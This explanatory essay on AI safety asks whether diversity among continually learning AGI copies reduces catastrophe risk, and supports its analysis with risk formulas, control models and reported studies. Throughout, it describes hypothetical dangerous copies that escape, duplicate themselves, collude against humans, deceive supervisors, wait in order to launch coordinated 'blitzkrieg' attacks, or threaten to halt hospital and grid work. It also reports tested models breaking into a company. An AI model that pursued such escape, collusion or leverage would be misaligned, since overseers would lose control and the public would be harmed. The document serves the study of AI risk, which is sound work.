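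Two of the assumptions favour variety. One is that a dangerous majority always succeeds. If good security held even a wholly dangerous population to a 10% chance of success, the risk from uniform copies would be a tenth of the calculated figure, and q would have to be below 1/(10N) for variety to lower the risk. The other is that when only a few copies are dangerous, each acts alone. Among 1,000 independent copies, about ten would typically be dangerous, and if they found each other and cooperated, their joint chance of success might be much more than ten times q.

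Variety never lowers the risk if each dangerous copy makes its own attempt, no other copy helps or hinders it, and a dangerous majority has no special advantage. This is because the danger function is concave. Each additional dangerous copy matters only if the earlier ones fail, so it adds less risk than the one before. For 1,000 copies with p and q both at 1%, the risk is 1% if the copies are alike and 9.5% if they are independent. If q is extremely small, the two risks are practically equal.

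So any benefit from variety has to come from interaction between copies, in one of two ways. If dangerous copies can achieve together what they could not achieve separately, it helps to keep their number low. The other possibility is that safe copies can stop dangerous ones, which depends on whether the safe copies would notice and act.

### Returning copies to a common starting point

A developer worried about drift could regularly reset every copy to the same checkpoint, a saved state that has passed its safety tests. After each reset, the test results would apply to every copy again, at least briefly.

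Frequent resets could prevent a lot of drift if the drift builds up slowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable problem at any one step. It cites simulations in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly from its starting point after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough guide because the variety of an agent's real experiences could make drift much faster or slower.

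The drawbacks of resets are that they erase what the copies have learned and make them alike again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the checkpoint has a hidden flaw that makes every copy dangerous and leads to catastrophe. Suppose also that a copy's rate of turning dangerous through drift starts at zero and rises steadily, adding up to 0.1% over a year, and that q is 1%. If 1,000 copies are left alone for a year, the flaw and the drift each contribute a risk of about 1%. Monthly resets would cut the risk from drift to about 0.08% but leave the risk from the flaw unchanged, so the total would fall from about 2% to 1.1%.

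That is a clear improvement, but it assumes that drift never repairs a flawed copy. If drift does repair some copies, resets undo the repairs. In Nardo's model, resetting the whole population amounts to setting ε back to zero. Starting from an ε of 30%, this would lower the risk from 58% to 10% if η were ½ and raise it from 3.1% to 10% if η were 4. A reset would also erase any defences that individual copies had learned. An argument that could persuade the original to abandon its values would work on every freshly reset copy, including those that had learned to see through it.

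Resets therefore suit a developer who trusts the checkpoint but worries about what a single copy could do. A developer who seriously doubts the checkpoint might instead reset different copies to different checkpoints. Training each checkpoint from scratch would be very expensive, but Nardo points out that alignment methods applied late in training can produce many variants from a single expensive run. These variants would still share any flaw that arose before they split.

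A reset also does not undo harm already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's memory does not reverse the payments it sent, the messages it deleted or the settings it changed. The proposed framework searches the agent's record for when the drift began and lists the changes the agent made from then on. Such a list would help after a mistaken payment but not after an irreparable catastrophe, so resets protect against the worst outcomes only if they happen before a copy acts.

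*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that values can spread through a shared memory. If the developer reset the copies but left such a memory in place, the copies could all pick up the same drift again. They would then have the disadvantages of both drift and uniformity.

### The chance of at least one very good copy

The at-least-one formula applies to rare copies that are unusually good just as it does to the dangerous ones discussed so far. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research group Forethought, makes this argument about people. It discusses how many people should hold power after a period of explosive AI progress if the future is to go as well as possible.

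The essay uses "bodhisattva" to mean a person who is strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, and roughly estimates that between one person in four and one in a million would qualify. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a group would need about 10,000 powerholders to be likely to include one.

One such person could matter a great deal through trade. In Forethought's model, most powerholders care mainly about the Milky Way and its neighbours, so they would trade away distant galaxies for little. Bodhisattvas can acquire these and fill them with flourishing beings. Their only competitors are "rivals", who want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas get half of the distant resources on average. Once there are enough powerholders that at least one bodhisattva or rival is likely, adding more makes the split more predictable but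 does not increase the bodhisattvas' expected share.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. The first few thousand powerholders still raise the expected value, because a future without a bodhisattva has little value to lose. Later, a bodhisattva is probably already present, and each new powerholder mainly adds a chance of a destroyer. If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival and 1 in a million is a destroyer, the expected value is about 9% of the best possible with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 18% with a million. Allowing for a wide range of destroyer rates, Forethought estimates that the expected value peaks at about 10,000 powerholders.

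The essay's overall conclusion favours 10,000 to a million powerholders. It gives destroyers less weight because the author thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could destroy so much. The essay also warns that these numbers depend heavily on guesses. For AI copies, the same disagreement is about the size of q.

The argument applies only partly to copies. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people, but copies that began in the same state might need many years to differ that much, if they ever did. Bodhisattvas can do good because they own resources and can trade them, whereas an exceptionally good copy working in a hospital would own nothing and might have no way to influence anyone beyond its users. Its values would also make no difference if a destroyer acted first.

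A good copy could still help by changing what others think. Forethought suggests that people reflect better on their values when equals disagree with them, and that someone with rare values might notice something important that everyone else missed. A copy whose unusual work had taught it to recognise a neglected kind of suffering could explain it to other copies and to people. But Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement among equals to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. If the same is true of copies, a developer could get much of this benefit from a few dozen varied copies, with far less risk than from a million.

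## Whether one dangerous copy could do irreparable harm

Whether variety among copies lowers the risk depends largely on whether q, a lone dangerous copy's chance of success, is below about 1/N. Nobody can measure q for a brain-like AGI, so any estimate must rest on what a lone AI might do and how everyone else could respond.

### Why good AIs might not be enough

Suppose one copy in 1,000 is dangerous and the other 999 are willing to stop it. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires. The good AGIs may also lack resources, and they may have to prevent bad AGIs from arising as well as respond to attacks.

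Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remedies he considers feasible are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that no longer accept correction from people, or building a vast defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them.

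It is especially hard to trust copies to guard one another, because each safe copy started out as the same system as the dangerous one and is still learning. A copy that guards the others this year might be dangerous next year. If the developer gives every copy the power to stop its peers, any copy that later turns dangerous will have that power too, which makes it more likely to do irreparable harm.

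*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 forum post, points out that a defensive AI acts for people or companies who must obey the law. An attacking AI can break into other people's computers, manipulate people and spend stolen money. The defender has advantages too, such as lawful funding, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. But if an attacker could take over without breaking any law, the defender might have no right to stop it.

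This is less of a problem for copies of one AGI while they run on the developer's own computers, because the developer owns them all and can switch any of them off without asking anybody. It becomes a problem if a dangerous copy escapes.

Even so, rules can hamper defenders. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, with limited immediate consequences. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company had to use Chinese open-weight models.

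Some harm might be irreparable even if the defenders had every permission they wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that secretly prepares a pandemic. Friendly superintelligences might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it would still take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime. A thousand sound copies could propose more vaccine candidates than one, but they could not make a clinical trial run much faster.

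The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general version of this worry. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be some. This is the weakest-link argument with people in place of copies. Bengio applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argues that once a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available, one or a few genocidal people are enough. Neither argument shows that a single AGI copy would have such power, only that having many copies would be dangerous if it did.

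### What a lone copy lacks

A copy does not become more capable by turning dangerous. At first, the other 999 copies are about as intelligent as it is, and they can draw on the developer's money, computers and staff. If the outcome depends on relative strength, as it does in most struggles for power, making all the copies more capable does not help the dangerous one. The example from Bengio and colleagues is about a superintelligence, and a copy at the level of a skilled human adult would find such an attack much harder.

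A dangerous copy would also need human help. Bengio and colleagues note that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on people to act in the physical world and on human industry for its energy and hardware. It might persuade, pay or blackmail people to help, but each time it approached someone who refused, it could reveal part of its plan.

A plan with many steps has to succeed at every one of them, so the common claim that attackers need only one success does not apply to it. If a dangerous copy's plan takes ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has only an 11% chance of going unnoticed. The copy could have other plans in reserve, but it would probably not get to try them after being caught once.

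How much these disadvantages matter depends on what the copy wants. Being outnumbered is a serious obstacle for a copy that wants to take control of the world and keep it, because it would have to defeat everyone else, including its peers. It could matter less to a copy that wants to cause destruction, which might need only one unprotected target. Most of the dangerous copies would probably prefer control, because they want to shape the future and would still need power stations and chip factories. But a copy might threaten destruction to gain control, or not care whether it survived.

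The risk also depends on what jobs the copies do. A copy that has spent five years in a tax office has not learned much about biology or computer security, and a copy that has specialised in either may know little about the other. Suppose p is 1%, and 10 of 1,000 copies have jobs that would give a dangerous copy a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 990 could do no irreparable harm. The risk of a catastrophe is then about 1%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 had such jobs. A developer could greatly lower the risk by giving the most sensitive work to a few closely watched copies, or to frozen systems that do not drift.

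### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* estimates whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage in several areas, though it calls these estimates speculative. It gives attackers a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. For persuasion, physical security and competition for economic roles, it finds the balance unclear or dependent on circumstances.

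The post's "single domain theorem" is that attackers defeat the whole defence if they can win in one area and winning there is enough for a takeover. Several imperfect layers of protection can add up to a strong one, but only if the attacker has to get through more than one. Averaging the strength of the defence over all areas would therefore be misleading, since excellent computer security would not make up for having no defence against a pandemic.

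Researchers have written most about computer security, and they disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the literature and finds nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, says that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that new developments may help attackers disproportionately. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes as significant and hard to measure. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains uncertain which side will benefit in the end, though attackers' capabilities are currently improving faster.

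Maschmeyer (2026), in *Deception and Detection*, makes the most definite case for defence. He says attackers need creativity and deception, which AI models struggle with, whereas defenders need to recognise patterns, which the models do very well. In his essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he expects attackers to have the advantage at first, while many organisations are slow to adopt AI defences, and defenders to have it in the long term. He points out that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion almost instantly with the help of AI agents. He also warns that better detection might lead attackers to put everything into one massive attack.

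Maschmeyer's argument is less reassuring about brain-like AGI. If such a system learns as people do, it could presumably become as creative and deceptive as they are, and it would then lack the weakness his argument relies on. The cyber evidence also mostly concerns attacks that victims can recover from by restoring files or rebuilding a network. It is therefore useful for judging whether a dangerous copy could break out or steal money, but much less useful for judging whether it could then do irreparable harm.

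### When many AIs can restrain one

*Redundant AI alignment* models how much the other copies help. Each of n AIs has a capability x, drawn independently from the same distribution, and a probability p of trying to escape human control. If one tries, the others can shut it down if their joint strength, C, is greater than its x. Otherwise, a catastrophe happens. The result depends on how the capabilities of separate AIs combine into C.

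Suppose first that the other AIs' capabilities do not combine, so that C is the capability of the strongest other AI. Then only the most capable AI can escape, and the risk is the chance that it tries. If p is 5% for every AI, the risk is 5% whether there are two AIs or two thousand. This is far lower than the weakest-link formula gives, because the strongest AI can stop all the others, but extra copies do not lower the risk further.

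Extra copies do harm if more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, since the best of a large group is usually more capable than the best of a small one. A reader's comment on *Redundant AI alignment* suggests that one reason more capable AIs might be more likely to go wrong is that they can find more ways to manipulate the people supervising them.

If the AIs pool their strength perfectly, C is the sum of the others' capabilities, and an AI can escape only if it is stronger than all the rest combined. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that one of the n AIs is that strong is 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. This chance is 50% for three AIs, 4% for five and about 1 in 360,000 for ten. With a p of 5%, the risk of catastrophe among ten AIs is about 1 in 7 million.

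Real cooperation would fall between these cases, so the model adds two terms:

C = a × M^(−c) × (total capability of the M strongest other AIs)

The AIs choose the group size M that makes C largest. The collaboration cost, c, represents the effort lost when more AIs work together. If c is 0, no effort is lost and C is a simple sum, apart from the factor a. If c is 1 or more, a group is never stronger than its best member.

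The asymmetry term, a, represents how hard it is to catch an AI compared with avoiding capture. A value below 1 favours the AI that is trying to escape. The post's author thinks a value below 1 is more likely than not, because the AI can hide its intentions until the best moment.

For copies that are all equally capable, the formula becomes simple. M sound copies can restrain one dangerous copy if a × M^(1 − c) is greater than 1, so M must be greater than (1/a)^(1/(1 − c)):

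| Collaboration cost (c) | M must exceed, if a = ½ | M must exceed, if a = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

If copies can cooperate without much difficulty, 999 sound ones can easily restrain one equally capable dangerous copy, even if escaping is ten times easier than catching. If cooperation is very difficult, their numbers hardly help. A developer might therefore gain more by making it easier for copies to work together against a threat than by running more of them, although this would also help dangerous copies collude.

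### Capabilities drift apart too

Continual learning changes copies' abilities as well as their goals, which weakens the protection that comes from the copies being equally capable. In *Redundant AI alignment*, improvements arrive at random, and each one multiplies an AI's capability by some factor. An AI that gets a few more improvements than average therefore pulls far ahead, and the gap between the best and the rest keeps growing.

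In the post's early period, the most capable of 200 AIs would typically be about 16 times as capable as the median one, and in its later period about 6,000 times as capable. The author does not know p, c or a, so the post tries many values of each. The values average 5% for p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for c, and are usually below 1 for a, with a median of about 0.37.

The post reports that in the early period, the risk is at most 15% with 10 AIs (95% confidence) and at most 1% with 200 (high confidence). In the later period, risks above 10% remain quite likely even with 200 AIs.

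The early figure for 200 AIs seems too optimistic for these assumptions. If p is 5%, c is 0.5 and a is 0.37, the formula implies that about two of the 200 would be strong enough to escape, and the risk would be about 9%, compared with 5% for a single AI with nobody to restrain it. If a were 1, so that neither side had an advantage, the risk would be only about 0.4%. In this model, a moderate advantage for the escaping AI is enough to make a large population riskier than a single AI.

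Some of the model's assumptions are also optimistic. It assumes that every other AI is a defender, even those that are also trying to escape. It compares strength but not speed, so it treats an AI that the others shut down after a week as harmless, although a week might be long enough to start a pandemic. It also gives each AI a single capability score, but a copy that is average overall could still be the best at the one skill an attack requires.

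On the first day, a dangerous copy of an AGI would have no lead over the other copies, but they would probably be dangerous too. Later, the others are more likely to be safe, but the dangerous copy is also more likely to have gained a lead. The others are most useful as a safeguard between these two points, when the copies' values have diverged but their capabilities have not yet diverged much.

A developer could try to prolong that period by sharing useful skills among all the copies without changing their values. That would be difficult if Byrnes is right that an AGI's values must keep changing as its knowledge does. Limiting how much computing power any one copy can use might be easier, though it would not remove differences in skill.

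### A dangerous copy that makes more of itself

In the calculations so far, copies become dangerous only by drifting, so a rare failure stays rare. But a dangerous copy is software, and it might duplicate itself. If one dangerous copy among 999 sound ones duplicated itself once a day, and each duplicate did the same, there would be 1,024 dangerous copies after ten days, more than the sound ones, and over a million after twenty.

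Bengio and colleagues write that an AI might copy itself to many computers across the internet because this would make it much harder to turn off. Bengio adds that an AI can combine what all its clones have learned, so duplication could make it more capable as well as more numerous. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber humans and have more resources, which would give the AIs an advantage if they coordinated. Duplicates would be well placed to coordinate because they would start with the same goals, unlike copies that had become dangerous separately.

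Whether a dangerous copy multiplies depends on how quickly people or other copies catch it. Suppose each dangerous copy has a probability s of being caught before it duplicates, and otherwise becomes two copies that each face the same odds. If s is at least 50%, the original copy and its descendants eventually die out. If s is lower, the chance that they die out is s/(1 − s). With s at 40%, they have a 67% chance of dying out and a 33% chance of multiplying until they run out of computers.

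A small difference in detection can therefore have a very large effect. If s is 50%, even ten dangerous copies would leave no lasting line, but if s is 40%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten lines keeps growing. These figures assume detection stays the same. It could improve, since catching one duplicate might well reveal the others, or get worse if the duplicates moved to computers nobody was watching.

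Dangerous duplicates can also win without a majority when they collaborate as well as the sound copies do. With a and c both at ½, they become too strong for the sound copies once they number more than a quarter as many. A single dangerous copy facing 999 sound ones would pass that threshold after eight doublings.

A dangerous copy's ability to duplicate itself has practical limits. Each duplicate needs hardware, and a brain-like AGI might need a lot of it. The dangerous copy would also need access to its own weights, which the developer could withhold. The developer can make more copies too, openly and on computers it already controls, so it could match the duplicates as long as it had more computing power and a copy it could still trust. It can also count the copies running on its own machines, even though it cannot easily see whether a copy's values have changed.

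## Whether the other copies would resist, and whether early failures give warning

The last premise of the diversity argument is that sound copies will check the unsound ones. If they don't, even a large majority of sound copies protects nobody. The main threat to this premise is collusion, meaning cooperation among AIs against the interests of the people they work for. Collusion takes no special skill, as the title of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* suggests. Copies that can work together well enough to stop a dangerous copy can also protect it.

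### Why varied AIs might fail to collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that developers can make collusion very unlikely even among highly capable AIs that nobody trusts. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates his case. In this arrangement, some AIs propose plans, others look for faults in them, and others track budgets and results, while people make the decisions. If any one critic can expose a deceptive plan, collusion requires every critic to keep quiet.

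Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder. A population of continual learners would meet only some of them:

| What makes collusion harder | Copies of a continual learner |
|---|---|
| There are many AIs | Yes |
| The plot fails unless everyone joins | Not if one copy can do the harm alone |
| The AIs have different histories and opposed goals | No at first, more so later |
| They can communicate only through limited channels | Depends on the developer |
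| Each decision is a one-off, and the others cannot observe it | No, because copies remember past dealings |
| They don't share knowledge of their situation | Partly, but they started with the same knowledge |

A plot is harder to keep secret when more copies must stay silent. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that it stays secret is 37% with 100 copies and about 0.004% with 1,000. This is the at-least-one formula again, except that here the one exceptional copy protects people. The formula still assumes independence, so if the copies share a reason to keep quiet, adding more of them makes little difference.

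Critics have pointed out that copies of one AI may see no reason to betray each other. Drexler agrees that this needs careful thought, and says that for some purposes a developer should treat several copies as a single source of information. He would give many of the checking roles to systems that are not copies. He also prefers fixed models, which start each problem with no past dealings to build on. Continual learners would lack that safeguard, but would slowly gain the different histories he wants.

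Drexler's claim is also narrower than the diversity argument needs. He argues that some arrangements of AIs would prevent collusion, which is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable. But it doesn't follow that copies would check each other in whatever arrangement their jobs and drift happened to produce.

### AIs that hold each other accountable

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the science fiction writer David Brin (2023) trusts rivalry more than careful design. He thinks people usually imagine AI as a corporate slave, a formless thing that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine, and that all three lead to disaster. He prefers AIs that are distinct individuals and compete under fair rules, as people do in markets, courts, science, democracy and sport.

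Brin sets three requirements. The most powerful AIs must have a reason to become separate individuals, since otherwise they cannot be rivals. They must gain something, perhaps memory or processing power, by exposing each other's faults. An AI that grows large while behaving well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none becomes too big for the others to compete with. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* he adds that this kind of accountability needs a diversity of types, designs and minds. In a 2026 restatement in Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, he calls such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

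Drift would give the copies some of the individuality Brin wants, and a developer could reward them for exposing each other's faults. But those rewards would also encourage false accusations. If one copy in 1,000 were dangerous and its rivals always accused it, while each sound copy had a 1% chance of being falsely accused, there would be about ten false accusations for every true one. Somebody would have to judge them all, and Brin agrees that competition needs rules and referees. He also admits that some AIs will cheat, and his answer is partly that people must at some point trust their children. Courts can restrain two rival companies because the courts are stronger than either, and a developer could restrain the copies in this way only while it was stronger than they were.

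### Rivals can still make a deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objected to Drexler that AIs much smarter than people would notice if they could all do better by cooperating, even if their goals differed. Two AIs that wanted completely different futures might both prefer removing humanity and tossing a coin for what was left over letting people switch them both off. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train a pair so precisely. Drexler replied that ruling out a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that a system can perform tasks brilliantly without being a mind with its own goals.

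*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* offers a version of the objection that relies on more ordinary assumptions. In its analogy, two colonial powers that hate each other meet a local tribe, whose leader tries to play them off against each other. The leader's offers are reasonable, but the two powers talk to each other far more often, understand each other far better, and can trade concessions on matters the tribe has never heard of. They eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense because they find it easier to negotiate with each other than with the tribe.

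This applies fairly strongly to copies, which began with the same mind and could probably predict each other better than any person could predict them. Drift would weaken that advantage but might never remove it.

A dangerous copy would still have to compare the deal with what people could offer. Suppose ten equally strong copies plot together, the plot has a 50% chance of success, and one of them at random then gets everything. Each copy has a 5% chance of winning. If a copy always wants more, people may be unable to promise it a reward for reporting the plot that is worth as much as that chance. If its wants are modest, it might well prefer a guaranteed reward, such as continuing to run with some computing power of its own. It would also have to believe the promise, so people have a reason to build a record of keeping such promises.

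Copies that conspire might also fail to agree with each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even the most intelligent agents may bargain badly. The American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that a conspiracy would hold together, but a failed conspiracy could still harm people.

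A commenter on the colonial example thought it overlooked the most likely alliance. AIs that are partly on people's side could unite around their shared concern for people, much as the democracies united in the Second World War, and the rest would form an alliance of convenience. This seems right if enough such AIs exist. The outcome would then depend on how many copies care about people, which is separate from how much they differ.

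### Different from each other, or good for people

Copies can differ greatly from one another and still all be dangerous. One might care only about its client's profits, another about approval, and another about solar cells. They would disagree about nearly everything, but none would mind if people came to harm. Their rivalry might delay a catastrophe, and some might report others to gain an advantage, but no copy would protect people for people's own sake.

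As copies drift apart at random, they also drift away from the values they were meant to have. If a copy's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, and all the copies start at the same good point and wander independently at random, the average squared distance between two copies is exactly twice their average squared distance from the start. Many of those changes might be harmless matters of taste. But if the reward code also pushes every copy in the same direction, that push moves them all further from the start without making them any more different from each other, so a developer who measured only how varied the copies were would miss it.

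The share of sound copies matters most when a dangerous copy looks for help. If 10 of 1,000 copies are dangerous and one of them approaches another copy at random, it has a 0.9% chance of finding an ally, and the rest of the time it reveals its plans to a sound copy. If 900 are dangerous, the chance of finding an ally is 90%. Even when most copies are sound, the one approached still has to act on what it hears. It might think the matter is none of its business or be open to persuasion, as many of the agents in Vaid's cheating experiments were.

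### The case for "neurodivergent" AIs

Hector Zenil's group makes the strongest claims for variety. It proposes an ecosystem of AIs with different goals, based on *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), later published in PNAS Nexus. In the paper, "agentic neurodivergence" means competing AIs whose goals overlap only partly with each other's and with people's.

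Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues begin by arguing that a general AI must be able to carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose an AI runs some program internally and gives steady answers only if that program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether an AI's behaviour would settle down would then also solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists. The researchers conclude that perfect alignment is unattainable and that developers should make use of misalignment.

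The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. Turing's result rules out a method that works for every possible program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program, built with proof in mind, behaves as intended. The result also applies just as much to an ecosystem of AIs. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use it to argue that AIs cannot be fully aligned with each other either, so people will always be able to find allies among them. But by the same reasoning, nobody can guarantee that the AIs will keep disagreeing.

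They also argue that if the agents are independent, the chance of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. But the chance that at least one turns harmful rises with their number, and the calculation does not cover what that one might do.

In the experiments, models including ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and Grok discussed ten contentious questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature even if that meant radical changes to civilisation. In some runs the models played roles, such as a conservation advocate or a problem solver with no regard for human values. A person joined in to provoke them, and two openly available models tried to talk the others into extreme positions. The researchers call such attempts "change-of-opinion attacks".

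The models mostly agreed, expressing agreement 87 more times than disagreement, and the tone grew more positive as the conversations went on, even after provocation. However, the range of themes usually widened, and the models remained more divided over universal basic income and the ethics of AI than over most other topics. The human provocateur was the only participant to make a large share of risky comments. According to King's College London, commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, which would also make them hard to correct if they already held one. Open models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views.

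These results support the proposal less than its supporters suggest. Models from rival companies, some with opposing roles, tended to converge, but a lasting ecosystem of differing AIs needs them to stay different. The results describe what models said in a debate, so they don't show whether a varied group would stop a member that was doing real damage. If other AIs can talk an AI out of a bad position, they can also talk it into one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues note that safety training may have steered the conversations, and they leave the question of whether any divergence would last to future research.

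### What the first caught attempt changes

Even if no copy reports another, people may notice an attempt that fails. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues call the at-least-one formula naive. They consider a developer that switches off all its AIs when it catches a clear and competent attempt at catastrophe, and keeps them off until it can show again that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

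Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed and another attempt follows. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so only the attempt that ends the sequence matters. Given that attempts keep coming, the chance of catastrophe is:

s / (s + c)

If s is 1% and c is 50%, this is 1/51, or about 2%. The limit holds however many attempts there are:

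| Attempts | Risk if nobody reacts to failures | Risk if everything stops at the first caught attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 2% |

This greatly weakens the weakest-link argument and changes when variety lowers the risk. Without any reaction to failures, variety lowered the risk only if a lone copy's chance of success, q, was below about 1/N, or one in a million for a million copies. With the strict policy, a large varied population carries a risk of about q/(q + c), whatever its size. A uniform population still carries a risk of p if its copies always succeed when they are all dangerous. Variety therefore lowers the risk if q is below about p × c. For p = 1% and c = 50%, that limit is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the earlier limit for a million copies.

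The 2% figure holds only if attempts are caught much more often than they succeed. If c were 10%, the limit would be 9%, and if c were 1%, it would be 50%. The 2% figure also covers only one round. If the developer restarted the copies after each round without learning anything, ten rounds would bring the risk to 18%.

Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent, because an AI that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work. If the chance of success started at 1% and doubled after every unnoticed failure, up to 50%, the total risk would be about 5%. They suggest allowing for this by giving AIs some practice attempts before estimating their chance of success. The problem would be bigger for copies that keep learning and share their notes than for frozen systems.

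A more serious exception is a simultaneous attack, which Clymer and colleagues call a "blitzkrieg". If ten copies act in the same minute, the developer cannot use the first failure to prevent the other nine attempts. If each copy has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten copies and 63% with 100, the same as if the developer never reacted to failures. The copies would need a signal to begin, and sending one might expose them. But a shared shock, such as news that the developer planned to switch them all off, could serve as the signal without the copies exchanging messages.

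A dangerous idea could also spread quietly before anyone acted on it. Clymer and colleagues compare this to sudden changes of ideology in human history, and consider it most dangerous when the converted AIs show no sign of it for a long time. Copies might also threaten to stop work in hospitals or on power grids unless the developer helped them escape. The more society relied on the copies, the harder it would be to switch them all off.

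### Would dangerous copies wait?

The strict policy helps only if some attempts fail first. Evan Hubinger, who expects advanced AIs to be alike in their alignment, also expects little warning if that alignment is bad. A deceptive AI whose goals differed from those of other AIs might act too soon, because a rival could act first or its developer could replace it with a system that had other goals. If all the AIs have the same goals, neither risk gives them a reason to hurry, so they can wait for the best moment and then act together.

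Rohin Shah replied that a warning could still come in five ways:

1. An AI too incompetent to count as either aligned or misaligned does something bad, and it becomes clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people.
2. A misaligned but incompetent AI tries a deceptive plan and gets caught.
3. A competent misaligned AI is about to be replaced, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
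4. A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
5. Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought that uniformity would make only the last of these less likely. Hubinger answered that coordinated AIs are less likely to bungle a plan, and that an AI with nothing to fear from its successor has no reason to gamble. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning of deception. Hubinger counted only cases where an AI already in use causes real harm through deception, while Shah also counted laboratory evidence if it could bring experts to agree.

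Another participant compared the AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one. If AIs learn to deceive and to judge their own chances before they are able to take over, their first attempt could succeed too. Shah accepted that this could happen but expected smaller deceptions first, since people don't wait until they can rule the world before they lie. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

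For copies that drift apart, most of this favours Shah. They would lack the common goals that let Hubinger's AIs wait patiently, and other copies could expose them. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that there would be no meaningful warning, but *Preparing for a warning shot* says that the way AI has developed makes this assumption weaker. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit this view. Hubinger's prediction remains a serious possibility for young copies, whose goals would still be nearly the same.

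### Rivals with a reason to hurry

According to the "AGI battle royale" argument, there would be a great many warnings. It assumes that misaligned AIs want to remake the world in incompatible ways, so each threatens the survival of all the others. An AI that waits grows stronger, but it also faces more rivals. Its chance of winning is roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that would then fight each other for control.

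Suppose a single AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity now, and that chance doubles every year. If the number of contenders triples every year, the AI's overall chance falls to 0.67% after one year and 0.44% after two, so its best option is to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. If the number of contenders grows by only half each year, its overall chance rises to about 7% after six or seven years, so waiting is better. The AIs with the least hope of growing stronger therefore have the most reason to attack early.

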